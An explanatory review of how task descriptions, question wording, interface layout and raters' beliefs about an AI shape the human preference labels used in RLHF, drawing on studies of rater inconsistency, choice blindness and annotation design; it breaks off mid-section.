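# How task descriptions and raters' beliefs about AI affect human feedback

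## How human feedback on AI is collected and what raters are told

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training an AI system toward outputs that people prefer. Developers use it mostly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A rater, a person paid or asked to judge AI outputs, reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Training then uses many thousands of these picks. Before the rater starts, the requester (the company or researcher who commissions the work) provides a task description, which explains what to look for, what kind of AI wrote the answers, what the picks are for, and who is asking for them.

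Few experiments on language-model feedback have directly tested whether the task description changes which answers raters pick when the answers themselves stay the same. In *Position: Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) suspected that plainer instructions would give better labels, but knew of no research on this. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), last revised in November 2026, still describes the effect of small interface changes as poorly studied. Lambert also knows of no open model whose developer has released all of its human preference data along with the collection methods. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) is an exception. It varied how a study presented language models to users and found that their ratings followed expectations more than performance. However, those users were forming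 an impression within one session, whereas paid raters produce training data. Much of the evidence therefore comes from related tasks in survey research, psychology and economics, and how well it applies to feedback on AI has to be argued case by case.

### One round of feedback

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected pairwise comparisons, in which a rater chooses the better of two outputs. Raters chatted with a model, saw two candidate replies at each of its turns, and chose the one to continue with. They could also mark how strongly they preferred it, but the researchers discarded the weakest preferences and counted each of the rest equally, as a win for the preferred reply. The paper reproduces the instructions given to raters, which include an example where a user asks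 what a flight from Dallas to Atlanta costs. In one reply, the assistant gives a price of $317 for a flight on October 8. In the other, it says that it cannot look up live information, suggests a search engine, and guesses a few hundred dollars.

A single choice teaches a model almost nothing, so the next stages use many at once. The standard method comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, a model that only continued text, into the instruction-following InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers. The researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers on about 13,000 prompts. For another set of about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each. Ranking four answers gives six pairs to compare,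 and ranking nine gives 36, so there were far more comparisons than prompts.

The researchers used those comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a number, higher for answers that raters would probably prefer. In the last stage, the language model, now called the policy, wrote answers to about 31,000 customer prompts, and the reward model scored them. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusted the policy toward higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it began. Contractors labeled nothing in this stage, so anything that had influenced their earlier choices, including the task description, could now affect the policy only through the reward model's scores.

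AI models now do much of the comparison work that people used to do, because their feedback is far cheaper. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs a dollar or more in 2026, sometimes above ten dollars, while a judgment by an AI model costs less than a cent. People still do some of the work, and Lambert reports that the industry continues to treat human data as a major technical advantage.

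### From choices to scores

The step from choices to scores needs a preference model, a formula that links how much a rater values each answer to the choice the rater makes. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each answer a score r and sets

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(r_A − r_B), where logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If the cautious answer about the flight has a score of 1.5 and the answer with the price has a score of 0.5, the difference is 1. Logistic(1) is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that raters will prefer the cautious answer in about 73 of 100 comparisons. Equal scores would give 50 in 100. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same prediction as 1.5 and 0.5 because only the difference matters, so a reward score can't be interpreted without another to compare it to.

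Training applies the formula in reverse, starting from the recorded choices and searching for scores that make them as probable as possible. For each comparison, the algorithm computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the current scores gave to the rater's choice. With the scores above, the loss is 0.31 if the rater picks the cautious answer and 1.31 if the rater picks the price. The algorithm adjusts the scores to reduce the total loss over the whole dataset.

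Raters disagree often enough for this to matter. In the InstructGPT project, contractors agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons, and Bai and colleagues found only about 63% agreement between their own researchers and their raters. If every pair were equally difficult and raters chose independently, 72.6% agreement would correspond to the favored answer winning about 84% of the time, or a score difference of about 1.6 in the formula. Real pairs vary a great deal in difficulty, so this number only gives a sense of scale.

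### What has to be true for the scores to mean anything

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, set out three assumptions needed to read those scores as human preferences: the rater has a preference between the answers, the task captures it, and pooling raters' choices recovers the true signal when they disagree. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe the last assumption statistically: for each pair of answers, there is one fixed probability that a rater prefers answer A, each label is a noisy draw from it, and enough labels will average out the noise.

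Ghafouri and colleagues still expect this picture to hold reasonably well where raters share an understanding of what they are judging, have lasting views, and use an interface that does not push them in one direction. Many comparisons between a plainly good answer and a plainly bad one probably meet these conditions. The picture is more likely to fail with contested or unfamiliar material, where the same person may score identical content very differently on two occasions. Textbooks have begun to make similar points. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats Bradley-Terry as a local approximation to a messier process and lists task instructions, fatigue and disagreement about values among the things that labels reflect. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference data as judgments made under instructions and time pressure, rather than ground truth like the answer to a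 sum.

Averaging many raters' labels is particularly unlikely to cancel out the influence of a task description, because every rater on a project usually reads the same one. A sentence in the instructions can push all of them the same way, whereas fatigue may push one rater toward A and another toward B. When the instructions shift all the raters together, collecting more labels only makes the shifted result look more certain.

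Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk let each score depend on the rater's state, such as stress, and point out that the reward model then fits an average over states. Scores can depend on the task description in the same way. Suppose the cautious flight answer wins 73% of comparisons under one description and 40% under another. Taken separately, the two sets of choices imply score differences of 1.0 and −0.4. If they are mixed in equal parts, the fitted difference is about 0.26, which is wrong for both groups. The ordinary formula has no term for the description, so the scores absorb its whole effect and attribute it to the answers.

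### The four parts of a task description

Task descriptions range from a line or two to what Lambert calls intricate documents, full of corner cases, that the data buyer and the company supplying the raters agree on. Their contents fall into four parts.

Raters use the question and rules to decide what to choose and how to settle hard cases. Bai and colleagues asked raters to choose the more helpful and honest reply, told them that lying isn't helpful, and otherwise largely let them decide what "helpful" means. Ouyang and colleagues wrote much more detailed rules and ranked the criteria differently for training than for the final evaluation.

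Instructions may also indicate what the labels are for. Anthropic's instructions told raters to choose a button near the middle when both replies had serious problems, to "avoid teaching the AI any sort of bad behavior". A rater who reads this knows that the choice will be used to train the AI. By contrast, OpenAI's instructions for a task on toxic text began by explaining that the company wanted to evaluate its models. Raters who aren't told the purpose may have to guess. OpenAI's researchers at one point asked contractors whether an output was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would end up using the text.

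The third part covers what the AI is and can do. Anthropic told its raters that the assistant had no internet access, couldn't ask a colleague, and often made up websites. Statements like these shape a rater's capability belief, the rater's idea of what the AI in training can do. The instructions rely on such a belief when they call the $317 flight answer terrible because the assistant couldn't possibly have had the information.

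Some raters can also tell who is collecting their feedback. In Anthropic's red-team task, raters tried to provoke harmful replies from an AI assistant. Anthropic told them that the project was confidential and that "we" had designed the assistant to be helpful, so they could tell that the people reading their work had also built the AI. Raters on other projects may know less, because developers often hire them through a data company.

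The table keeps the two flight answers the same and changes one part of the description at a time. The starting description has four parts: raters should choose the more helpful and honest answer, their choices will train the assistant, the assistant has no internet access, and a software company is asking. The last column contains reasoning about what could happen, not results.

| Part changed | New wording | How the choice could move |
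|---|---|---|
| Question and rules | Choose the answer a traveler could act on at once | Toward the $317 answer, which is specific |
| What the labels are for | Your choice decides which reply this one customer receives | Either way: the rater now weighs a single reply and has less reason to punish a bad habit |
| What the AI is and can do | The assistant can look up live fares | Toward the $317 answer, which may now be true |
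| Who is asking | A university group that studies false claims by AI is asking | Toward the cautious answer, if the rater guesses what the group expects |

When a task description omits a detail, raters' assumptions about it still affect their feedback. A rater who is told nothing about whether the AI has internet access will still assume something, probably from experience with other chatbots. Raters may also miss details that the description includes. Eckman and colleagues note that survey respondents tend to skip instructions, especially when they think they already understand the concept.

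### Framing, demand and the experimenter

A framing effect occurs when people judge the same items differently because the task is described differently. In a textbook example, people make different choices about a medical treatment when told it has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% mortality rate, although the two figures mean the same thing.

The two wordings in that example are equivalent, so any difference in how people respond to them looks like an error. But much of what a requester might tell a rater adds information. A rater who is told about live access to fares, for example, ought to take it into account. A framing effect in the broad sense therefore doesn't prove that the rater made a mistake.

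Demand characteristics are cues from which participants infer what a researcher hopes to find. For example, the title "Help us catch AI lies" on a labeling task would be one. Participants who notice such a cue may go along with it, ignore it or push against it, so knowing that the cue is present is not enough to predict how it will affect the labels.

An experimenter effect is a change in results caused by the expectations, identity or conduct of the person running the study. Feedback projects are open to such effects because researchers often talk with their raters. The InstructGPT team answered contractors' questions in a shared chat room, and Anthropic's researchers discussed difficult cases with their regular raters on Slack. This contact probably improves the labels, but it can also let the researchers' own leanings influence the ratings. For example, raters can work out what a researcher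 wants from an offhand remark.

### Wanting something different or reading the task differently

When a new task description changes raters' choices, the reason may be what they value or how they interpret the task. Ghafouri and colleagues illustrate the second possibility with the word "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. These raters can disagree about an answer even if they value the same things, because each is answering a different question.

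A model from survey research distinguishes several ways a rater's answer can change. As Eckman and colleagues summarize it, a person understands the question, retrieves relevant information from memory, integrates it into a judgment, and fits that judgment to the available options. People may go back and forth between these steps. A definition of "helpful" affects how raters understand the question. A reminder that the user is frightened or in a hurry may affect their judgment by giving one consideration more weight. A rater who wants to please the requester can understand the question, reach a judgment, and then report a different one. A new fact about the AI doesn't fit neatly into any of these cases, because it can reverse a choice without changing the question or the rater's values.

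If two groups of raters read the question differently, the requester needs to fix the instructions, and which group has better values is irrelevant. If a description has changed what raters weigh, clearer wording will not remove the difference, and someone has to decide which considerations should count. Requesters can rarely tell from the labels alone which has happened. Giving raters the same items twice does not help much either, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, because a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean informative will look perfectly consistent. Requesters need other methods, such as interviews in which raters explain how they understood the question.

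## How firmly raters hold the preferences they report

A task description can influence a rater's choice most when the rater has not already made up their mind. A rater who thinks an assistant should never invent a price will pick the cautious flight answer under almost any instructions, unless they say that the price is real. But if a rater has never considered whether an assistant may invent a price, they have to decide on the spot, and the description is one of the few things on the screen that can help.

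### From no opinion to a stable preference

Ghafouri and colleagues rank raters' answers by how much they reveal about what the rater values. The least revealing are non-attitudes, answers from people who have no opinion. In a 1964 study of public opinion, Philip Converse found that many people who were asked the same political question months apart gave answers that were close to random. People without an opinion may still answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Offering "I don't know" as an option greatly changes the distribution of survey answers.

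Constructed preferences are in the middle. People form them while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people don't have a complete ranking of their options before they are asked. Part of the evidence comes from preference reversals, in which people choose A over B but rate B higher on a scale.

Stable preferences are the most firmly held. People who have them give the same answer on different days and when a question is reworded without changing its meaning. Their answers also fit their related views and predict what they do.

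The effect of a task description should depend on how firmly a rater holds a preference. If the rater has no opinion, almost any hint can change the choice. If the rater is still constructing a preference, the description can make one consideration more prominent. A rater with a stable preference should choose differently only if the description adds a relevant fact or changes the question.

Constructed preferences still carry some information. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a rater who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and that training on that preference can be defensible. But a labeling project that uses a single task description samples only one context, so the requester never learns that the rater would choose differently in the other 25%.

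### Repeated and reworded items in two datasets

To see how much of this instability there is in feedback on AI, Ghafouri and colleagues reanalyzed two public datasets. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), 1,500 people rated the replies they received in live conversations with language models. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100.

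The reanalysis looked for very similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. The median rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of pairs in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms. The PRISM figure probably overstates the problem, because raters scored replies from up to four models to their opening prompt. Many pairs that share a prompt therefore probably contain different replies, and the task was meant to elicit different scores for different replies.

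A stricter check found 44 cases in which a rater scored identical replies from the same model to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One rater scored "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, an answer that could look balanced or evasive. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They attributed four to confusion or inattention, such as a middling score for a reply that only repeated the prompt, and one to a real but unsettled view.

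These cases can't show how common instability is, because the researchers selected them for having different scores. Some may not come from separate occasions, because after the opening turn PRISM showed people two replies from the same model at once, and the two replies to a simple greeting could easily be identical.

Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers compared each person's scores within three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent. The two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 comparisons. In the most extreme case, a rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximize the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

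The group averages better indicate what a reward model would learn from the ratings. Between two versions of a question about reverse-engineering an app, 22% of raters changed their rating by more than 30 points, but these changes largely canceled out, and the averages were 48.2 and 49.3. For the reactor prompts, the averages were 79.6 and 64.7, a gap that collecting more ratings would not remove. However, part of this gap may reflect a difference in meaning between the prompts, because a single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and a reader could take "maximize reactor power output" for an engineer's question.

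### Noise or a different view

One way to handle raters who may have no real opinion is to drop them, but this can change the results. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters in PluriHarms flipped the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by 13.2 points.

Their appendix supports smaller effects. The 13.2 points are the gap between the average ratings of the more and less consistent halves of raters, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points. For the labels, the researchers simulated panels of five raters. Panels drawn from the consistent half reached a different majority from panels drawn from all raters on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11.3%. In a separate count, panels from the inconsistent half differed on 11 prompts. The published 18.6% looks like the sum of the two counts, 28 out of 150.

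Even with the smaller numbers, filtering makes the labels stricter, because the more consistent raters saw more harm (the correlation between a rater's inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65). Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency is more than symmetric noise. But random answers on a scale with fixed ends average near the middle, so careless raters would look permissive wherever careful ones score above 50. Permissive raters might also simply disagree with the others about what is harmful.

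The measure of inconsistency can't distinguish between these explanations. It divides the variance of a person's ratings within one theme, such as self-harm or privacy, by the variance expected in random sets of the same person's ratings. Someone who answers at random gets a ratio of about 1. Someone who judges each request by its apparent intent may also get about 1, because they rate a counselor's question about self-harm as low in harm and a request for encouragement to self-harm as high. A rater who considers the whole subject dangerous will get a much lower ratio and probably give higher harm ratings too. The filter could therefore be selecting people who judge by topic over people who judge by intent.

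Some evidence suggests that PluriHarms raters hold distinct views. Li and colleagues found that more educated, male and liberal raters gave lower harm ratings, although the demographic and psychological traits they measured explained only 2.3% of the variance. More persuasively, they gave GPT-4.1 one person's ratings of 100 prompts and had it predict that person's ratings of the other 50. Its predictions were off by 19.6 points on average, compared with 25.4 when it was given the group's average ratings instead, so individual raters have patterns that the average hides.

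Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographics, politics and psychological traits hardly predict who is inconsistent, so filtering out inconsistent raters doesn't disproportionately exclude an obvious social group, though it could still exclude people who hold a particular opinion. To check, a requester would have to show raters the same prompts again later. A permissive rater who gives the same low score a week later probably means it. Without such repeats, it is hard to justify dropping raters because their scores vary within a theme, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether doing so would improve a reward model.

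### Defending a rejected answer

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how well raters keep track of a choice they have just made. Fifty people recruited through Prolific each compared 20 pairs of AI replies from Anthropic's published feedback data. After half of these choices, a new page showed only the chosen reply and asked the rater to justify the choice. On four of the 20 trials, the page instead showed the rejected reply, under the words "You selected this response as the better one."

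Raters objected in only 18 of the 200 swapped trials (9.0%), and 39 of the 50 raters never objected. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In the original experiment, which used photographs of faces, people caught 13% of the swaps as they happened.

One of Wu's raters chose a reply explaining how Lucifer's name came to be linked with the planet Venus. The page then showed the rejected reply in its place, which called Lucifer a planet, and the rater praised it as "specific and accurate". Of the 200 justifications, 42 drew on the reply the rater had rejected, and 71 were too vague to trace to either reply. But 69 matched the reply the rater had originally chosen, even though the rater did not mention a swap, so these raters seem to have remembered something of their reasons.

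Some raters may also have noticed the swap and said nothing. Wu counted only explicit objections, but nine people who never objected described the swap in a questionnaire afterward. A paid worker who suspects a glitch may well keep working without mentioning it.

The experiment suggests that raters often have a weak memory of why they chose an answer, and that many will readily give reasons for the one they rejected. A written justification is therefore poor evidence that the rater held a firm preference. The original choice was not necessarily arbitrary, though, because a person can choose for a good reason and then forget it, and Wu never had people choose again between the same two replies. The raters' choices agreed with the dataset's existing labels 56.1% of the time, which is low, but random choices would almost never reach that rate across 1,000 choices. The low agreement also suggests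 that many of the pairs were close, which would make a swap easier to accept.

### Which judgments a description should change most

If raters often build their preferences while answering, task descriptions should matter most for close pairs and for questions about values.

A larger shift on close pairs is expected partly from the arithmetic of the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose a new task description adds 0.5 to the score difference in favor of answer A. If the answers were level before, the share of raters choosing A rises from 50% to 62%. If A was already ahead by 3, the share rises from 95% to 97%. This would happen even if raters held all their preferences equally firmly, so a larger shift on close pairs wouldn't show that anyone was constructing a preference. The prediction about values is more demanding because it requires the description to change the score difference more on value-laden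 questions than on factual ones. Testing it means comparing value-laden and factual pairs that start from the same split.

A pair also has to be close for the individual rater, and an even split in the group doesn't guarantee that. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) had 82 people choose which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Choices on one pair split 53% to 47%, yet on average people made their own more frequent choice 86% of the time, when random choices would have given about 60%. On pairs where nearly everyone agreed, the figure was about 99%. Most people had a view on the evenly split pair but disagreed with each other, so a new description might hardly change the group's choices.

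*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study of the same kind, had similar results. It followed 404 people over three to five sessions and found that they changed their answers to repeated pairs 6% to 20% of the time, more often when the choice involved harder trade-offs. Some people appeared to simplify their decision rule as the sessions went on, so noise does not explain all of the change.

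For AI replies, the closest evidence is a small retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), in which ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same reply again in 17 of the 29 cases where they had first called it slightly better, and in 34 of the 46 where they had called it much better. Stronger preferences held more often, as expected, but with so few comparisons the difference could be due to chance. Raters may be more consistent when describing replies than when choosing between them. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), a study of how similar models' responses are, raters who saw a pair again in reversed order never changed their rating by more than one point on a five-point scale.

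Raters' general values can also be more stable than their judgments of particular models. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of the PRISM participants after two years, and 92% agreed that their original statement of how AI should behave still reflected their preferences, though it is easy to agree with one's own words. When the same people both rated and ranked four models after talking to them, the two methods picked the same favorite only 68.8% of the time. Chance would give 25%, so the participants clearly had preferences, but the method of asking still affected which model came out as the favorite.

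The prediction about values probably needs narrowing. In earlier choice-blindness studies that Wu cites, people noticed a third to a half of the swaps when the answers concerned their own moral and political attitudes, far more than with faces or AI replies. A new task description may therefore do little to change long-held moral views. It is more likely to change answers to questions that set two of a rater's values against each other, or that the rater has never considered.

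This evidence shows where judgments are unstable, but not whether a task description moves them. A direct test would have raters judge the same pairs twice under one description, to find the pairs on which each person wavers. In a third round, a random half of the raters would get a new description while the rest kept the old one. If the prediction is right, choices should shift more in the group with the new description than in the other group, and the extra shift should be largest on close pairs and pairs that involve conflicting values. If the extra shift is just as large on pairs that raters had judged consistently, then holding a preference firmly does not protect it from the description's influence.

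## How the wording of the question changes the answers

A requester can rewrite the question and its rules without telling raters anything new about the AI, the purpose or who is asking. Schoch, Yang and Ji (2020), in *This is a Problem, Don't You Agree?*, describe three ways the wording could bias people who evaluate computer-generated text. They did not test their hypothetical sample wordings on anyone.

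Positive or negative framing makes one option look better before the rater has judged it. Suppose a researcher wants to compare sentence A, from a new system, with sentence B, from an older one. The question "How much more fluent is sentence A versus sentence B?" favors A because it assumes A is more fluent, and a rater who finds B more fluent has no obvious way to say so. A neutral wording is "How do sentence A and sentence B compare in terms of fluency?"

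Rules can also create demand characteristics. Suppose the new system ends every sentence with a period, and the researcher tells raters that a period is more formal than an exclamation mark, without quite noticing the connection. Raters may work out which system the researcher favors and give it higher ratings to please the researcher. But they may also just be applying the rule, which would shift the ratings as much.

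Anchoring occurs when people judge things against a starting point and adjust too little. A researcher who has spent months reading the new system's output may choose example sentences that resemble it. Raters then judge both systems against those examples, which favors the new one.

Readers of published evaluations can rarely check whether the wording of the questions affected the answers. Schoch and colleagues sampled 81 papers on text generation from 2019 and 2020. Of the 51 that included human evaluation, only 8 reported the wording.

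### Asking for a fact or a verdict

A requester can ask raters whether a reply breaks a rule, or ask only about the facts and apply the rule afterward. If the rule forbids medical advice, the question could be "Does this reply break the rule?" or "Does this reply contain medical advice?" The two questions seem interchangeable, and the factual one seems more objective.

*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) found that asking people which features an item has gives different results from asking them whether it breaks a rule. The researchers wrote four fictional rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a code for dogs in an apartment building, and guidelines for forum comments. Each rule prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal, and the researchers collected 2,000 images or comments to judge against it. For each item, 20 people marked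 which features were present without seeing the rule, and a person's answer counted as a violation if they marked any of the three. Another 20 people read the rule, judged whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their judgment.

The facts group's answers produced more violations under all four rules. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. When the researchers tested each item separately, the two groups differed significantly on 37.8% of the meals, and on 63.3% of the meals that people found hard to agree on. For comments the figure was only 3.5%, no more than a test at the 5% level could produce by chance. The effect was therefore weakest for the text comments, which most resemble AI replies.

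Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a verdict could harm someone, whereas a factual mistake only misdescribes the world. They also tested whether knowing the context explained the difference, but people who marked features after learning, for example, that the clothes were for an office or school still differed from people who gave verdicts. Asking about "compliance" instead of "violation" made no significant difference, so the gap was not due to the positive or negative wording that Schoch and colleagues warn about. It also didn't matter whether people gave the verdict before or after the facts.

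Part of the gap may arise because people who mark several features have more chances to make a mistake than people who give a single verdict. If a careless person wrongly marks each feature 5% of the time, about 14% of harmless items will end up with at least one mark, which is enough to count as a violation. The facts group marked 11 of the 12 features more often, which suggests that the extra chances for error don't explain the whole gap. But people who had just decided that an item broke no rule had little reason to mark any features, so this comparison is not independent of the verdicts.

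The gap also appeared in models trained on the labels. Measured against people's verdicts, models trained on factual labels wrongly flagged more violations, and they lost about as much accuracy as when 20% to 40% random errors were added to the training labels. A developer who wants a model to reach the verdicts people would reach should therefore ask people for verdicts. But if the aim is to enforce a rule strictly, the leniency in people's verdicts may be a problem.

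### Rules that invite or suppress personal views

Requesters also have to decide whether they want raters to give their own opinions or consistently apply someone else's. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) illustrated the difference by having 60 people label 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They randomly assigned 20 people to each of three versions of the task.

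In one version of the task, raters answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" In another, raters had detailed guidelines and answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" A control version used the second question with only a short definition of hate speech. Pairs of raters agreed on 73.9% of posts when they gave their personal views, 93.7% with the detailed guidelines, and 72.5% with the short definition.

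Chance would produce fairly high agreement here, because most answers fell into one category. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for this, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.20 when raters gave their personal views, 0.78 when they had the guidelines and 0.15 when they had only the short definition. The impersonal question therefore did not increase agreement by itself, and raters who had only a short definition seem to have relied on their own views. A requester who replaces "Which reply do you prefer?" with "Which reply is more helpful according to our criteria?" may see very little change unless the criteria are detailed enough to decide hard cases.

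High agreement under detailed rules shows that raters applied the rules in the same way, but the rules may still be bad. If the requester wants to learn what people think, low agreement may be the correct result. The 72.6% agreement that Ouyang and colleagues reported for InstructGPT therefore reflects their instructions as well as their contractors. Röttger and colleagues advise requesters to choose one aim and state it. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a disagreement is a difference of opinion or a mistake.

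### Adding a fact about the author

Instructions can also draw raters' attention to facts about an item that they might overlook. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) tested this in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* with tweets in African American English, a dialect in which some words that offend outsiders are ordinary greetings. Raters said whether each tweet was offensive to them and whether it could seem offensive to anyone.

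One group saw only the tweets. A second group also saw a software estimate of each tweet's dialect and was told to treat it as a clue to the author's race. The instructions for the third group encouraged raters to consider the author's likely race. No one was in more than one group, and five people from each group rated each of the 1,351 tweets in the sample, which also included tweets in other dialects.

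When raters were asked whether a tweet in African American English could offend anyone, 42.5% of answers were "yes" with no added information, 33.1% when raters were told the dialect and 30.1% when they were told the author's likely race. When they were asked whether the tweet offended them personally, the share fell from 26.9% with no added information to 18.0% when they were told the likely race. It fell to 23.2% when they were told the dialect, but this difference was not statistically significant.

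Knowing the dialect can help a rater understand a tweet correctly, so these raters may have been making better judgments. But Sap and colleagues acknowledge that people may also have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, and about 75% of their raters were white. Both explanations fit the ratings, but comparing both groups with raters who speak the dialect and have no such instructions could separate them.

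Asking about "anyone" instead of "you" changed the answers even more than the added information did. When raters had no information about a tweet's author, "yes" answers rose from 26.9% with "you" to 42.5% with "anyone". Some of this increase is to be expected, since a tweet that offends the rater offends someone. Still, a company that trained a filter on answers to the "anyone" question would remove far more tweets.

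### One screen or two, a rating or a choice

Raters' answers can also depend on how the questions are arranged. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had 917 people label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language, using five layouts. Everyone read the same definitions and examples, and three people labeled each tweet in each layout.

| Layout | Labeled hate speech | Labeled offensive |
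|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

Raters applied the "offensive" and "hate speech" labels least often when both appeared on one screen. Kern and colleagues suspect this design is the most common because it needs the fewest clicks. Someone who has ticked "offensive" on that screen can move on without considering hate speech, while a separate screen requires an answer. When raters went through all the tweets twice, once for each label, they applied each label more often if it came first, possibly because they had tired by the second pass.

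The order of the two screens for a single tweet mattered much less. Kern and colleagues report the 1.4-point difference in hate speech labels as clearly significant, but by a rough calculation from the published counts, it is only about two standard errors. An earlier experiment they cite found a larger effect. Raters labeled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when the hate speech question came first and 39.3% when it came second.

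The layouts may have changed how readily people applied the labels more than how they understood them. The researchers trained a separate model on the labels from each layout, and the models did no better on labels from their own layout than on labels from the others. If each layout had led people to a different concept of hate speech, each model should have done better on labels from its own layout.

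For AI replies, a more basic design choice is whether raters score each reply separately or compare two. Lambert calls this the largest decision in collecting preference data, and most developers train on comparisons. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students do both on 720 pairs of replies from Anthropic's public dataset. In one task, the students scored each reply from 1 to 5. In the other, they chose the better of two replies, or neither. The same two students rated each pair in both tasks, and the researchers deliberately left "quality" undefined in the instructions.

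Raters did not clearly agree more when they compared replies directly than when they scored them. The two raters reached the same result on 59% of pairs with direct comparisons and on 54% when the researchers derived preferences from their scores (kappas of 0.40 and 0.38). The same rater's scores and direct choice also often differed. They favored the same reply, or both gave a tie, in only 60% of cases. In 12%, the rater scored one reply higher but chose the other.

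Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the two formats may measure related but different things. However, nobody repeated the same format, so some of the inconsistency could have appeared even if the task had not changed. In the three-day retest from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, where the task stayed the same, people kept 68% of their choices, not far above 60%.

The researchers also found that the two formats produced strong disagreement on mostly different pairs, and they attribute this to the format. But with only two raters per pair, a strong disagreement can easily happen by chance and might not recur even if the identical task were repeated. A better test would have several raters judge each pair twice in each format.

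### Judging the outcome or the decision

RLHF algorithms also depend on what raters think they are comparing. When an AI takes several actions in a row, the developer has to decide what the scores in the Bradley-Terry formula measure. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could get raters to judge by a measure the algorithm already assumed.

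The most common measure is partial return, the total reward that the AI collects during the stretch of behavior that raters see. For two paths across a map, the preference model is

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(return_A − return_B).

The alternative is regret, which measures how far the AI's moves fall short of the best ones available. Let V\*(s) be the most reward that the AI can expect from position s onward, and Q\*(s, a) the most it can expect if it starts with move a. The regret of a path is the sum of V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a) over all its moves. A path made only of best moves has zero regret, and raters should prefer the path with less:

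P(A preferred to B) = logistic(regret_B − regret_A).

Suppose a vehicle is six moves from its destination. Each move subtracts 1 point, reaching the destination adds 50, and each coin adds 1 point once. The best possible total is 50 − 6 = 44. Path A makes three moves away from the destination and collects two coins. Path B makes three moves toward the destination.

Path A has a partial return of −3 + 2 = −1, and path B has −3. If raters judge by partial return, the formula predicts they will choose A about 88% of the time. But A leaves the vehicle nine moves away, so the best total it can still reach is −1 + 41 = 40, which gives a regret of 4. Path B can still reach 44 and has no regret. If raters judge by regret, they should choose B about 98% of the time.

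An algorithm that assumes the wrong measure will misjudge the rewards. For example, if raters choose B because it leads toward the destination, an algorithm that assumes they judged by partial return will infer that B's three moves earned more reward than the moves that collected the coins.

A third measure, change in expected return, is useful when moves can have random results. It adds the reward collected on a path to the value of the path's final position, then subtracts the value of its starting position. This equals regret with the sign reversed when nothing is random, but otherwise a lucky result can raise it even if the decision was poor. In the paper's lottery example, winning is better than losing, but buying a ticket is a bad decision either way. Regret and change in expected return both assume that the AI will continue as well as possible, although raters may believe otherwise.

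### Showing, training and asking

The raters in these experiments judged short paths in a game like the one above, where a delivery vehicle gained 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. They learned the point values first. The researchers could therefore calculate which path scored better on each measure and count how often raters preferred that path.

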